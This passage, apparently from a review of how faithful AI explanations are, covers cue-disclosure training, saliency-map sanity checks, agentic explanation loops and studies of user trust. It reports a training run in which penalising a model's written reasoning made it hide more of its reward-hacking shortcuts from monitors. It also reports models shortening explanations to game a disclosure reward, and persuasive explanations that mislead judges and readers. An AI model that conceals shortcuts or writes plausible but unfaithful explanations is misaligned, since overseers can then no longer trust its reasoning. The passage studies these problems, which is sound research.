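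CC-SHAP is a slightly more independent check because it leaves the reasoning intact. Its score rose in 42 of 48 cases after training on a corruption test, and in all 12 after training on the weight-based test. Some of those rises were tiny, and several models had little room to improve because they started above 0.9 out of 1. The score would also rise if training made the reasoning and the answer draw on the same words for any other reason. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, who introduced CC-SHAP in 2024, argued that such tests are better understood as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another.

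### Rewarding a model for mentioning a cue

Cheah and colleagues trained models on cues instead. In their example, an evaluator asks a model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the evaluator inserts the word "secretly" into the question, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Only that word changed, so it must have caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

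Let I be 1 if the cue changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the cue and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for each explanation is:

reward = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

A model therefore earns the reward by mentioning cues that mattered and leaving out cues that didn't. To evaluate the trained model, Cheah and colleagues use the correlation between I and M over a whole dataset, a score called Phi-CCT. If a to d are the numbers of explanations in each of four groups, it equals:

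(a × d − b × c) ÷ √[(a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d)]

Here a and b are the numbers of influential cues that the model mentioned and left out, and c and d are the same numbers for harmless cues. Suppose 50 of 100 cues change the answer, and the model mentions 40 of those and 10 of the other 50. The score is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) ÷ 2,500 = 0.60.

Cheah and colleagues balanced their data so that half the cues were influential. A model that always or never mentions the cue therefore earns an average reward of 0.5 and shows no correlation between mentioning a cue and being influenced by it. During reinforcement learning, the model received each question with its own answer and wrote 16 explanations of that answer.

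Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were trained with two kinds of cue: single words inserted at random places, and opinions such as the teacher's. Phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen with random words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 with opinions. If both kinds of error are equally common, 0.664 means the model handles about 83 per cent of the cues correctly. The improvement also carried over to new datasets, with a score of up to 0.691 on StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning.

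The opinion scores may be wrong. Cheah and colleagues also trained the models on a simpler task, answering yes or no when asked whether a cue had changed their answer, and the paper reports the same three scores for it (0.664, 0.607 and 0.691). Three exact matches are unlikely, so one set is probably a copying error.

Models trained on the yes-or-no task learned to detect influential cues but didn't mention them in their explanations. They often wrote that the inserted word had no effect. A model can therefore have the information an explanation needs and still leave it out, which is a good argument for rewarding disclosure directly.

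Training on one kind of cue helped little with the other. Llama trained on random words reached 0.178 on opinions, which Cheah and colleagues take as a hint that the model learned something more general than a habit of repeating inserted words. Training Llama on opinions didn't transfer to random words, and Qwen showed no such transfer in either direction. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained to disclose a teacher's opinion will disclose other influences.

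### Checks for gaming

Cheah and colleagues looked for two ways a model might earn the reward without explaining itself better. The first is copying large parts of the question, so that the cue appears somewhere in the explanation. They measured copying by the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the question. This share did not increase significantly in the cases where the model correctly mentioned an influential cue.

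The other possibility was that the model would write less to avoid mentioning a harmless cue by accident, and its explanations did become systematically shorter, particularly when they left the cue out. Cheah and colleagues call this strategy "risk-averse" and acknowledge that it may remove context that people need to oversee the model. Their claim to have ruled out gaming is too strong, although shortening can't produce the whole gain, because the model still has to mention the influential cues.

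The experiment detects a mention by looking for forms of the inserted word, and neither check addresses this method. It would count "Jordan secretly stayed late because he is generous" as a mention, although that sentence doesn't say that "secretly" affected the answer. It would also miss an explanation that said Jordan "hid what he was doing", which does refer to the cue.

Before training, Cheah and colleagues labeled which cues influenced the model, and they didn't update these labels as the model changed. They warn that part of the improvement may come from the model's decisions drifting toward the old labels. In that case the model would have become more predictable without disclosing more, much as Hsia and colleagues' wrapper raised comprehensiveness by changing the model's responses to fragments.

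The reward also covers only influences that someone thought to insert. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no inserted cue. Given 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", models altered facts or switched their method to support an answer they seemed to favour from the start. On hard mathematics problems, they also reached correct answers through plainly illogical steps without acknowledging it. A model could learn to mention every teacher's opinion and still reason in these ways.

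### Penalising what the reasoning says

Developers can also affect a model's written reasoning by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good grade without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.

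Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning and signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

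If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26 per cent increase applies to their number, it would have taken about 126 at the end. The number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious terms would have reported a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

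Comparing individual cases shows the difference from Cheah and colleagues' reward most clearly. The last column simplifies Google's run to a penalty that depends only on the text.

| What happened | What the explanation does | Cheah and colleagues' reward | Penalty on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue or shortcut affected the answer | Mentions it | 1 | Yes |
| The cue or shortcut affected the answer | Leaves it out | 0 | No |
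| It had no effect | Mentions it | 0 | Yes |
| It had no effect | Leaves it out | 1 | No |

A penalty on the text always rewards the model for leaving the shortcut out, whereas Cheah and colleagues' reward favors silence only when there was nothing to disclose. But their reward requires a way to find out what affected the answer without relying on the explanation, which they get by asking the question again without the cue. A developer applying the same idea to shortcuts needs another way to detect them in the model's work, and any undetected shortcut would teach the model that silence is correct.

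Google's evidence comes from a small run that wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, which supports the idea that the penalty caused the decline. At the end of the penalised run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained useful to a monitor, though less than before. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

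## Refining explanations until readers approve

The penalty in Google's run depended only on what the model wrote. Reader approval has the same weakness, because readers usually see an answer and its explanation but not the computation that produced the answer. A developer who revises explanations until readers like them makes the explanations more plausible, but whether they also become more faithful depends on what else guides the revisions.

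### How plausibility becomes a target

Developers can score plausibility during tuning in several ways. They can measure how closely explanations agree with human highlights, as ERASER does, or ask users to rate explanations for helpfulness or clarity. They can also have a language model rate them, which is cheap enough to do for every draft.

Suppose a film-review classifier is trained on reviews from two websites. Reviewers on one site wrote long sentences full of commas and liked nearly everything, so the classifier learned to count commas. It labels "A warm, beautifully acted film, if a little long" as positive because of the two commas. Annotators marked "warm" and "beautifully" as the words that make the review positive, so a truthful explanation, which highlights the commas, gets a score of 0 for agreement with them. A false explanation that highlights those two words scores 1. Users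 and model judges would probably prefer the false explanation too, because commas are a poor reason to call a review positive.

A model that relies on a spurious cue should receive an implausible explanation, because its reasoning is implausible. A loop that rewards plausibility discards that explanation, and with it the developer's best chance of noticing the fault. The same reward would do no harm if the classifier relied on "warm" and "beautifully", but the developer wanted an explanation to find out whether it does.

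*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an image-classification study in which implausible explanations led people to underestimate the system's accuracy, compared with plausible ones. A developer who truthfully explains an odd but accurate model may therefore lead users to trust it less than they should.

The different kinds of approval don't match one another well either. Schuff and colleagues cite Kayser and colleagues (2021), who compared ten automatic scores with people's ratings of written explanations. The best score had an average rank correlation of only 0.29 with the ratings. Schuff and colleagues also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2020), in which participants rated one of two decision-support systems as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other.

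Another problem with model judges is that an explanation can change their verdict on the answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests language models that grade answers to questions about images. The judges see each answer by itself, with an ordinary explanation, or with a deliberately persuasive argument. Some answers instead come with generic or unrelated text, to check whether any extra words would have the same effect. In one part of the test, GPT-5.4 mini wrote plausible but clearly wrong answers to 70 easy questions and then argued for them. The paper concludes that a plausible explanation is enough to mislead the judges. A developer who uses such a judge to refine explanations could end up selecting for arguments that sway the judge.

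### Eleven drafts of advice for rice farmers

Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, followed an explanation through ten rewrites. They trained a random forest to predict rice yields from 37 variables describing the soil, the weather and the farmer's methods. The data were 66 observations from 28 fields on one farm in Fukushima, Japan. SHAP then estimated how much each variable influenced the predictions, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, turned the results into advice:

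1. Claude received a chart of the 20 most influential variables and wrote recommendations for farmers. This was round 0.
2. The researchers asked it which further figures would improve the recommendations, and it wrote code to produce them.
3. They ran the code on the farm's data and gave Claude the results.
4. Claude rewrote the recommendations using both the old and the new material.

The process ran for ten rounds, each consisting of steps 2 to 4. Twelve crop scientists with doctorates and 14 language models from five companies then scored all eleven drafts from 1 to 7 on clarity, conciseness, practicality, specificity, relevance to the farm, attention to costs, and scientific credibility. Each evaluator saw the drafts in random order, without the round numbers.

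| Evaluators | Round 0 | Best round | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

Both groups' ratings rose over the first few rewrites and then fell. The language models still rated the last draft above the first, while the crop scientists rated it much lower than the first.

The early gains came mostly from added detail. The first draft advised "shallow flooding during hot periods". By round 3, the text recommended water 3 to 5 centimetres deep during cool periods, and protective covers if the temperature stayed below 22 °C for more than five days. The experts' score for specificity rose by 2.17 points, more than any other score. The same passage also told farmers to keep daily maximum temperatures above 25 °C, which they can't do in an open field.

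The scores for costs followed a different pattern. From round 4 on, Claude added estimates of return on investment and, later, simulations of financial risk, although the data contained no prices, costs or other economic variables. The experts' score for attention to costs peaked at 4.67 in rounds 7 and 8 and was still 4.50 in round 10, when the five criteria other than costs and conciseness averaged about 2.3. The language models' score reached 6.93 out of 7. The criterion was whether the advice dealt with costs and the farmer's financial limits, which invented figures satisfy as well as real ones.

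Yamaguchi and colleagues collected the ratings afterwards and never gave them to Claude, so this isn't a direct case of Goodhart's law. The loop had no measure of quality. The prompt asked for more figures in every round, and Claude kept adding them until it had produced 93. It made eight more figures in round 10, after examining in round 9 whether more complex analysis helps farmers.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest using model judges to decide when to stop revising. The judges' scores were 1.4 to 2.3 points too high on every criterion, but a judge only needs to rank the drafts correctly to find the best one. For the average score, the judges' and experts' rankings had a correlation of 0.76, though with eleven drafts the uncertainty was large (0.09 to 0.94). The best judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro, came within one round of the experts' peak on seven of eight scores (the seven criteria and their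 average). The worst, Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on one.

They therefore recommend testing candidate judges on a small set of drafts that experts have scored, excluding judges related to the model that writes the advice, and having experts check the chosen draft. They present this as guidance from a single case. If a team keeps the best of 14 judges, that judge's score will be partly due to luck, as with the best of twenty measurement settings, so it may do worse on the next task.

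The study covers one farm, one crop and one language model, and no farmers took part. Its ratings also measure the quality of advice rather than faithfulness. None of the seven criteria measures whether the text matches the SHAP values, let alone the random forest. The credibility criterion measures agreement with established agronomy, so if the forest had relied on a chance pattern in the data, a draft that reported this truthfully would have lost points. Many of the added analyses, such as correlations between variables, describe the farm's data rather than the forest. The round 3 draft may therefore give the best advice without being the best explanation of the model.

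### Checking a narrative against its source

Rewriting works better when the writer's sentences can be checked for errors against an outside source. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, also had language models turn SHAP values into prose, but they checked each draft against the SHAP table. They used 100 random forest predictions across five datasets, including predictions of whether a student would pass an exam and whether a bank customer was a good credit risk. Each narrative had to explain the four most important features.

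A language model first extracts three facts about each feature from the narrative: its rank in importance, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and its value. A simple program compares these with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches, and the writer revises the text. If past failures rank fourth in a student's table but appear in the narrative as the "most critical" factor, the program reports a rank error.

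The researchers tried several kinds of feedback. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, three of them gave these results:

| Feedback to the writer | Narratives with errors at the start | After one revision | After two revisions | Rank accuracy after two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of errors | 30 | 6 | 3 | 0.990 |
| Errors, with instructions for fixing them | 30 | 10 | 8 | 0.960 |
| The same, with comments on the flow of the text | 30 | 22 | 25 | 0.878 |

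Rank accuracy was 0.905 at the start. In a longer run with up to nine revisions, most of the five language models made nearly all their progress in the first two and then levelled off. None ended up below its starting point, whereas the rice advice did. This is partly because the revisions stop once the program finds no mismatch in the narrative. The rice experiment had no such check, so Claude had no way to know that round 3 was good enough.

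The comparison has limits, since one study rated advice and the other counted mismatches. But the last row of the table comes from the same study as the other rows, and it shows the effect of adding a style critic to the loop. The critic was meant to make the text flow smoothly, and it often suggested grouping together the factors that raised a prediction. Because readers take the order of the factors as their order of importance, this introduced errors in rank. Sometimes the critic even proposed reversing a feature's effect so that it would make more sense.

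The language models writing the narratives also did this without being asked. For one student, the SHAP table showed that a lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the narrative described it as a disadvantage, which is what most people would expect. This is the comma problem in a real experiment, where the language model replaced a surprising fact about the predictive model with a claim that sounded sensible.

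A narrative can include an odd effect and still read well. In one case from the diabetes data, the critic suggested saying that a patient's youth "paradoxically" increased the predicted risk. The word marks the effect as odd without hiding it.

The same check guides the revisions and produces the final score, so there is no held-out score. Some of the improvement came from making the text easier to check. Given only a list of errors, Claude added phrases like "the second most impactful factor", which the extracting model could hardly misread and people probably find clearer too. He and Martens read the failed narratives and found some arguably correct, but they didn't look for faulty narratives that had passed. The scoring also counts a missing value as correct, so a writer can avoid errors by saying "many" instead of a number.

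More importantly, the check assumes that SHAP is faithful to the model. If SHAP misdescribes the random forest, a narrative that matches the SHAP table perfectly will repeat the mistake. The narratives also give reasons that the table doesn't contain, for example that many past failures indicate low engagement with education. The program checks the rank, sign and value of "failures" but not the reason, which may be the part that readers remember.

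### Testing each claim on the model

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, check claims against the explained model instead of another explanation. Their method, FAX, starts like the others, with a language model that consults explanation tools and writes a draft. It then treats the draft as a set of guesses:

1. It splits the draft into separate claims.
2. It notes the evidence for each one, and marks those that rest only on SHAP, a summary of past events or the writer's general knowledge.
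3. It plans up to three tests per doubtful claim, preferably ones whose outcome the claim predicts.
4. It runs the explained model on altered inputs and labels each claim corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
5. It rewrites the explanation, removing or correcting refuted claims and leaving out inconclusive ones or marking them as uncertain.

The main tests use Crafter, a simple game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Suppose the draft explanation is that a game-playing model made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and test whether the model still makes the pickaxe. If it does, the iron wasn't needed for that decision.

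Kim and colleagues trained one model to play the game to find diamonds, another to collect as many items as possible, and a third to avoid attacking monsters. A language model that knows the game can invent a sensible reason for almost any move, but a good explanation has to fit the particular player. Their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, contains 41 questions about these players, such as "Why does the model not run away from monsters?"

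To score an explanation, an evaluating language model derives five predictions from it. Each prediction consists of a change to the scene and the move that the explanation implies the player will then make. The program makes the change, runs the player and checks whether its move matches the prediction. The fidelity score is the share of correct predictions. The evaluator also rates the explanation's fluency from 0 to 1.

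| Explanation | Fidelity score (higher is better) | Fluency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Draft from the tools, not revised | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Draft revised after general reflection | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Draft revised after testing its claims (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.97 |

All the texts by language models were nearly perfect in fluency, so a reader who judged them by style would have had no reason to prefer FAX. The most useful comparison is the row for general reflection, where the language model reconsidered and rewrote its draft without running any tests, and the score hardly changed. When Kim and colleagues scored revisions of the same drafts side by side, FAX did better than reflection on 34 of the 41 questions, by 0.22 on average. At least in this game, then, a language model asked to improve its explanation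 also needs information about the explained model that can contradict the draft.

FAX checks its claims by editing the scene and running the player, and the benchmark scores them the same way, so part of its lead comes from preparing for that kind of test. One language model, Qwen3-32B, both wrote and evaluated the explanations. With a smaller evaluator from the same family, FAX scored 0.28 and the best alternative 0.17. Each explanation is tested on different predictions, so one that makes a few simple claims may get an easier test. Even with these advantages, more than half of the predictions drawn from FAX's explanations were wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether these explanations help people predict the players' moves.

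On three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, FAX scored 0.70 and a language model with no tools scored 0.74, where guessing would give 0.50. The language model could apparently predict the classifiers' outputs from its general knowledge of such data. Kim and colleagues then removed each classifier's most important feature, such as blood glucose for diabetes, and retrained it. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the model without tools fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures). Plausible explanations can score well on a fidelity test if the explained model behaves as people expect.

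FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the same process without verification. Verification also requires permission to run the explained model on altered inputs. If a bank's model refuses a customer a loan, the customer won't have that permission.

### When the explained answer is wrong

People who can't run such tests have to judge an answer partly by its explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that when an answer is wrong, a faithful explanation may expose the faulty reasoning. An explanation that only sounds right makes the wrong answer look correct. Several experiments from 2026 examine how people respond.

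*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received an AI system's advice with or without plain-language explanations. The advice came as one combined recommendation or broken down by type of input. When the advice was right, explanations raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. When it was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

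Explanations helped overall and did no measurable harm. But the study found no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad, since their effect on agreement did not differ significantly between the two. If explanations simply make people agree more often, whether they help or harm depends on whether the system is usually right.

People may keep trusting an inaccurate system even after repeated use. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments in which people had repeated conversations with assistants that argued for true or false claims. Participants learned how far to rely on an assistant only if the experimenters told them the right answers. Without this feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded people as well as one that had always been right. User ratings collected without such feedback would be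 a poor guide to accuracy.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 participants AI answers with explanations that varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Some answers were wrong and came with explanations designed to make them convincing. Participants reported trusting these explanations almost as much as ordinary ones. The most effective ones resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning that suited the subject. They worked best on harder questions and on factual subjects such as medicine and business. A developer who refined explanations for high ratings might well arrive at the same style without intending to deceive.

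An explanation can also mislead readers when every statement in it is true. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested explanations of a biased model on people recruited online. Each participant saw one of three versions with different numbers of extra components, all technically correct but useless for judging whether the model was fair or accurate. These additions led people to support the model without good reason. A check like FAX's could pass all of these components because it tests whether a claim is true, not whether the explanation leaves out something more important.

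An unhelpful explanation can serve as a warning that the answer is wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether a language model's answers were correct after reading its chain of thought, a summary of it, or another kind of explanation. They found the chain of thought unhelpful for 36 per cent of the questions and the summary for 43.6 per cent. In those cases they trusted the answer less, and most of the answers were wrong. When they found either one helpful, they tended to assume that the answer was right. A developer who revised the unhelpful explanations until readers approved would remove this warning without correcting the answers.

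One kind of explanation in the experiment did better by giving arguments both for and against the answer. Participants rated it helpful 72.4 per cent of the time, and among the explanations they found helpful, it led to the most accurate judgments and the least trust in wrong answers. It gives readers a reason to doubt a wrong answer, though it may still reveal little about how the model reached its answer.

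## Sanity checks with randomised models

People trust saliency maps partly because the maps look sensible. When a map traces a bird's outline, people naturally conclude that the classifier relied on the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. Its output looked strikingly similar to the maps from some explainers.

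Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people can't tell by looking at a saliency map whether it depends on the model. They proposed testing this by randomising the model's weights and checking whether the map changes.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers. In the main version, the evaluator randomises the layers in turn, from the last, which produces the class scores, back to the first, and makes a new map of the same picture after each step. Another version randomises only one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the rest. A fully randomised network has learned nothing, so if its map of a bird matches the trained network's map, the match can't come from anything the trained network learned.

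Adebayo and colleagues' second test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network does no better than guessing on new pictures. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation is the same for a model trained on these as for one trained on the real diagnoses, it didn't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

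Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues used three, each of which equals 1 for identical maps:

- Spearman's rank correlation measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. They computed it with the signs of the importance numbers and again on the absolute values, which treat evidence for and against a class alike.
- The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the maps patch by patch.
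- The HOG correlation compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

The tests used the large ImageNet classifier Inception v3 and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The gradient method and Grad-CAM both passed. Grad-CAM combines the signals in the network's last convolutional layer, weighting each by its effect on the class score. Guided backpropagation works like the gradient method but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner maps. It failed because those maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. They were also among the most similar to the edge detector's output.

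Integrated gradients fell in between. The bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but the correlation with signs included dropped to zero almost at once. The method multiplies a gradient term by the pixel's difference from a baseline, usually black, so even a random term produces a noisy copy of the picture.

The network's architecture can also produce a sensible map without training. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the picture, and even a random filter reacts differently at an edge than in a plain area. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a one-layer network, where several explainers behaved like edge detectors.

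Deciding which methods passed required some judgment. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed about as high as guided backpropagation's, so a team that used only SSIM might have concluded that both methods failed.

### Signs and blank pixels

Two of the inventors of integrated gradients, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), objected before this paper appeared. *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* replied to the workshop paper named in its title, in which Adebayo and colleagues had reported rank correlations near 1.0 for integrated gradients on handwritten digits.

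Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each of them an importance of exactly zero, whatever the network. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation between two networks' maps. If 80 per cent of the pixels are zero in both maps and the rest are unrelated, the rank correlation of the absolute values is about 0.98.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. They got almost the same figure, 0.424, by multiplying digit images by random numbers. When they instead kept all the pixels and restored the signs, the correlation fell to 0.0. They noted that rescaling each map to use the full range of colours hides the overall size of its values, which shrank towards zero as the network became random.

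Sundararajan and Taly claim only that the workshop paper hadn't shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy. The later paper reports correlations both with and without signs, so the two groups mostly agree on the numbers. But a person looking at an unsigned heat map may still see the same digit for a trained and a random network, and Sundararajan and Taly accept that researchers need better ways to draw these maps.

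### When a random network's map is already right

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame some of the failures on the choice of images. With an image of a digit, a random network's map may highlight the digit because the image contains nothing else, while the trained network's map highlights it because the digit determines the label. Both maps could therefore be correct even though they match.

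They therefore propose to average over the tasks that a picture could belong to. Write S(x; M) for the map of picture x under model M, Mₜ for a model trained on task t, and M′ for a random model. The effect of the model on the map is:

effect = sum over tasks t of [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

The original test uses only the ordinary task. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks on which the correct map should differ from the map for a random network. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they paired photographs from two groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation and the gradient method both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random one.

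Guided backpropagation therefore does depend on the weights, at least on these tasks. This doesn't validate its maps of ordinary photographs, though. If a random network gives the same map of a bird, the map is no evidence that the trained network learned to look at the bird. Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps from tasks they designed, and conclude only that the check may be too weak to choose between explainers.

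Results also vary with the task. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions about images don't carry over directly to text. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports that integrated gradients did fairly well under randomisation in a weather-forecasting model, both for Hurricane Laura and for 100 other forecast targets.

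### Why noisy maps do well

Guided backpropagation and LRP both do poorly when evaluators rank explainers by how much their maps change when the model is randomised. But Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that both methods clearly beat several gradient-based methods on a removal test. The test used 1,000 ImageNet images and replaced the 30 regions that the explainer rated highest in each image with blurred copies. Binder and colleagues found two causes for the conflict between these results.

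One is that SSIM rewards noise. For each patch of two maps A and B, it includes the factor:

(2σ_AB + C) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Two maps of independent noise have an average covariance of zero, which makes the factor small. The maps then score as highly sensitive to the weights. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so their low SSIM may partly reflect this resemblance rather than any dependence on what the network learned.

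The other cause is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, whether trained or random. A faithful explainer must then give the lake's surface low importance both before and after randomisation.

Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed a neuron through random weights, and every neuron in one group is at least five times as active as any in the other. When the more active group raises the neuron's output, the chance that the other group raises it by more is at most about 6 per cent, according to a theorem in the paper. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its class scores remained significantly correlated with the original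 ones, so a faithful map should also stay partly the same.

They recommend using the check only to establish whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank explainers that pass. Several of them helped invent LRP, one of the methods that did badly, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on LRP. Their removal test is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, it feeds the network partly implausible images.

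### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned these criticisms into two new tests. The smooth version randomises from the bottom layer upwards and averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of each picture before measuring similarity. Smoothing made the gradient methods look less sensitive, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest SSIM gap between explainers fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so this kind of noise seems to account for a small part of the differences.

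The efficient version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's importance numbers into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, written ξ, which is high when the numbers are spread evenly over the bins. With e for the trained network's map and ê for the fully randomised network's, the score is:

score = [ξ(ê) − ξ(e)] ÷ ξ(e)

A higher score is better, on the assumption that a random network should give a less orderly map. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. A map of pure noise is about equally disorderly before and after randomisation, so it scores about 0. The test needs only two maps per picture, and the order of randomisation no longer matters.

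The new score ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient method and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. It also ranked random importance numbers lower than the original test had. In some settings, though, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP scored slightly below the random numbers. All the explainers changed to some degree under randomisation, so they would all pass a yes-or-no test for change.

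Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the tests give stable results under small disturbances and different results under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score over 16 settings was 0.65 for the efficient version, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.61 for the original. Each new version beat the original in 12 of the 16 settings. The improvement is modest, and not every difference was statistically significant. A drawback of smoothing is that the test scores an averaged map that the user never sees.

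### Random language models

Researchers can apply the same idea to sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder and kept the language model as it was. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the reverse and trained ordinary autoencoders on randomised language models. They used the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

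- the trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance
- the same, except that it kept its trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each word fragment at the input and output
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each word's embedding, so that a word looked different every time it appeared

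For each autoencoder, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model described 100 directions, using the texts that activated each one most. It then used each description to judge whether the words marked in other texts were the ones that activated the direction. The score is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

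On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. Across the model family, the random versions were generally closer to the trained model than to the control, both on this score and on reconstruction.

Random versions of the smallest models, such as the one with 70 million parameters, were exceptions and scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which autoencoders did clearly better on trained single-layer language models and chess models than on random versions. They suggest that language is a special case because many of its concepts correspond to rare words. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare.

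Heap and colleagues did separate the trained model from the random ones with a different measure, the number of different word fragments that activated each direction. In the random models, most directions responded to one or a few fragments, such as "small" or "tasks". In the trained model, the variety increased in later layers, and some directions responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions.

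The descriptions of the random models may have been true. If a direction responds only to "tasks", then describing it that way is faithful, even though the network never learned anything. But a high score isn't evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders fail to find such things in trained models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, turns the idea into a statistical test. A finding about a trained network counts only if it is stronger than what the same method finds in randomised networks. When the paper applied this test to probing classifiers, some discoveries disappeared and many measured effects became much smaller. The paper still calls ruling out such false findings "a low bar".

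### What a pass proves

The 2022 survey *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* describes dependence on the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. For example, an explainer could use the network's weights and the picture to seed a random number generator, and return the numbers as a map. The same network and picture would always give the same map, but changing a single weight would give an unrelated one. The maps would be worthless, yet the explainer would pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests with similarity near zero.

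Hedström and colleagues' efficient test would catch it, because the maps are equally noisy for trained and random networks. But that test misses other errors. If we scramble the pixels of every map from an explainer that passes, using the same new order each time, the maps highlight the wrong places. The rank correlation between the trained and random maps and the entropy of each map do not change, because neither depends on where the pixels are. Reversing every sign, so that evidence for a class appears as evidence against it, also leaves the signed rank correlation unchanged.

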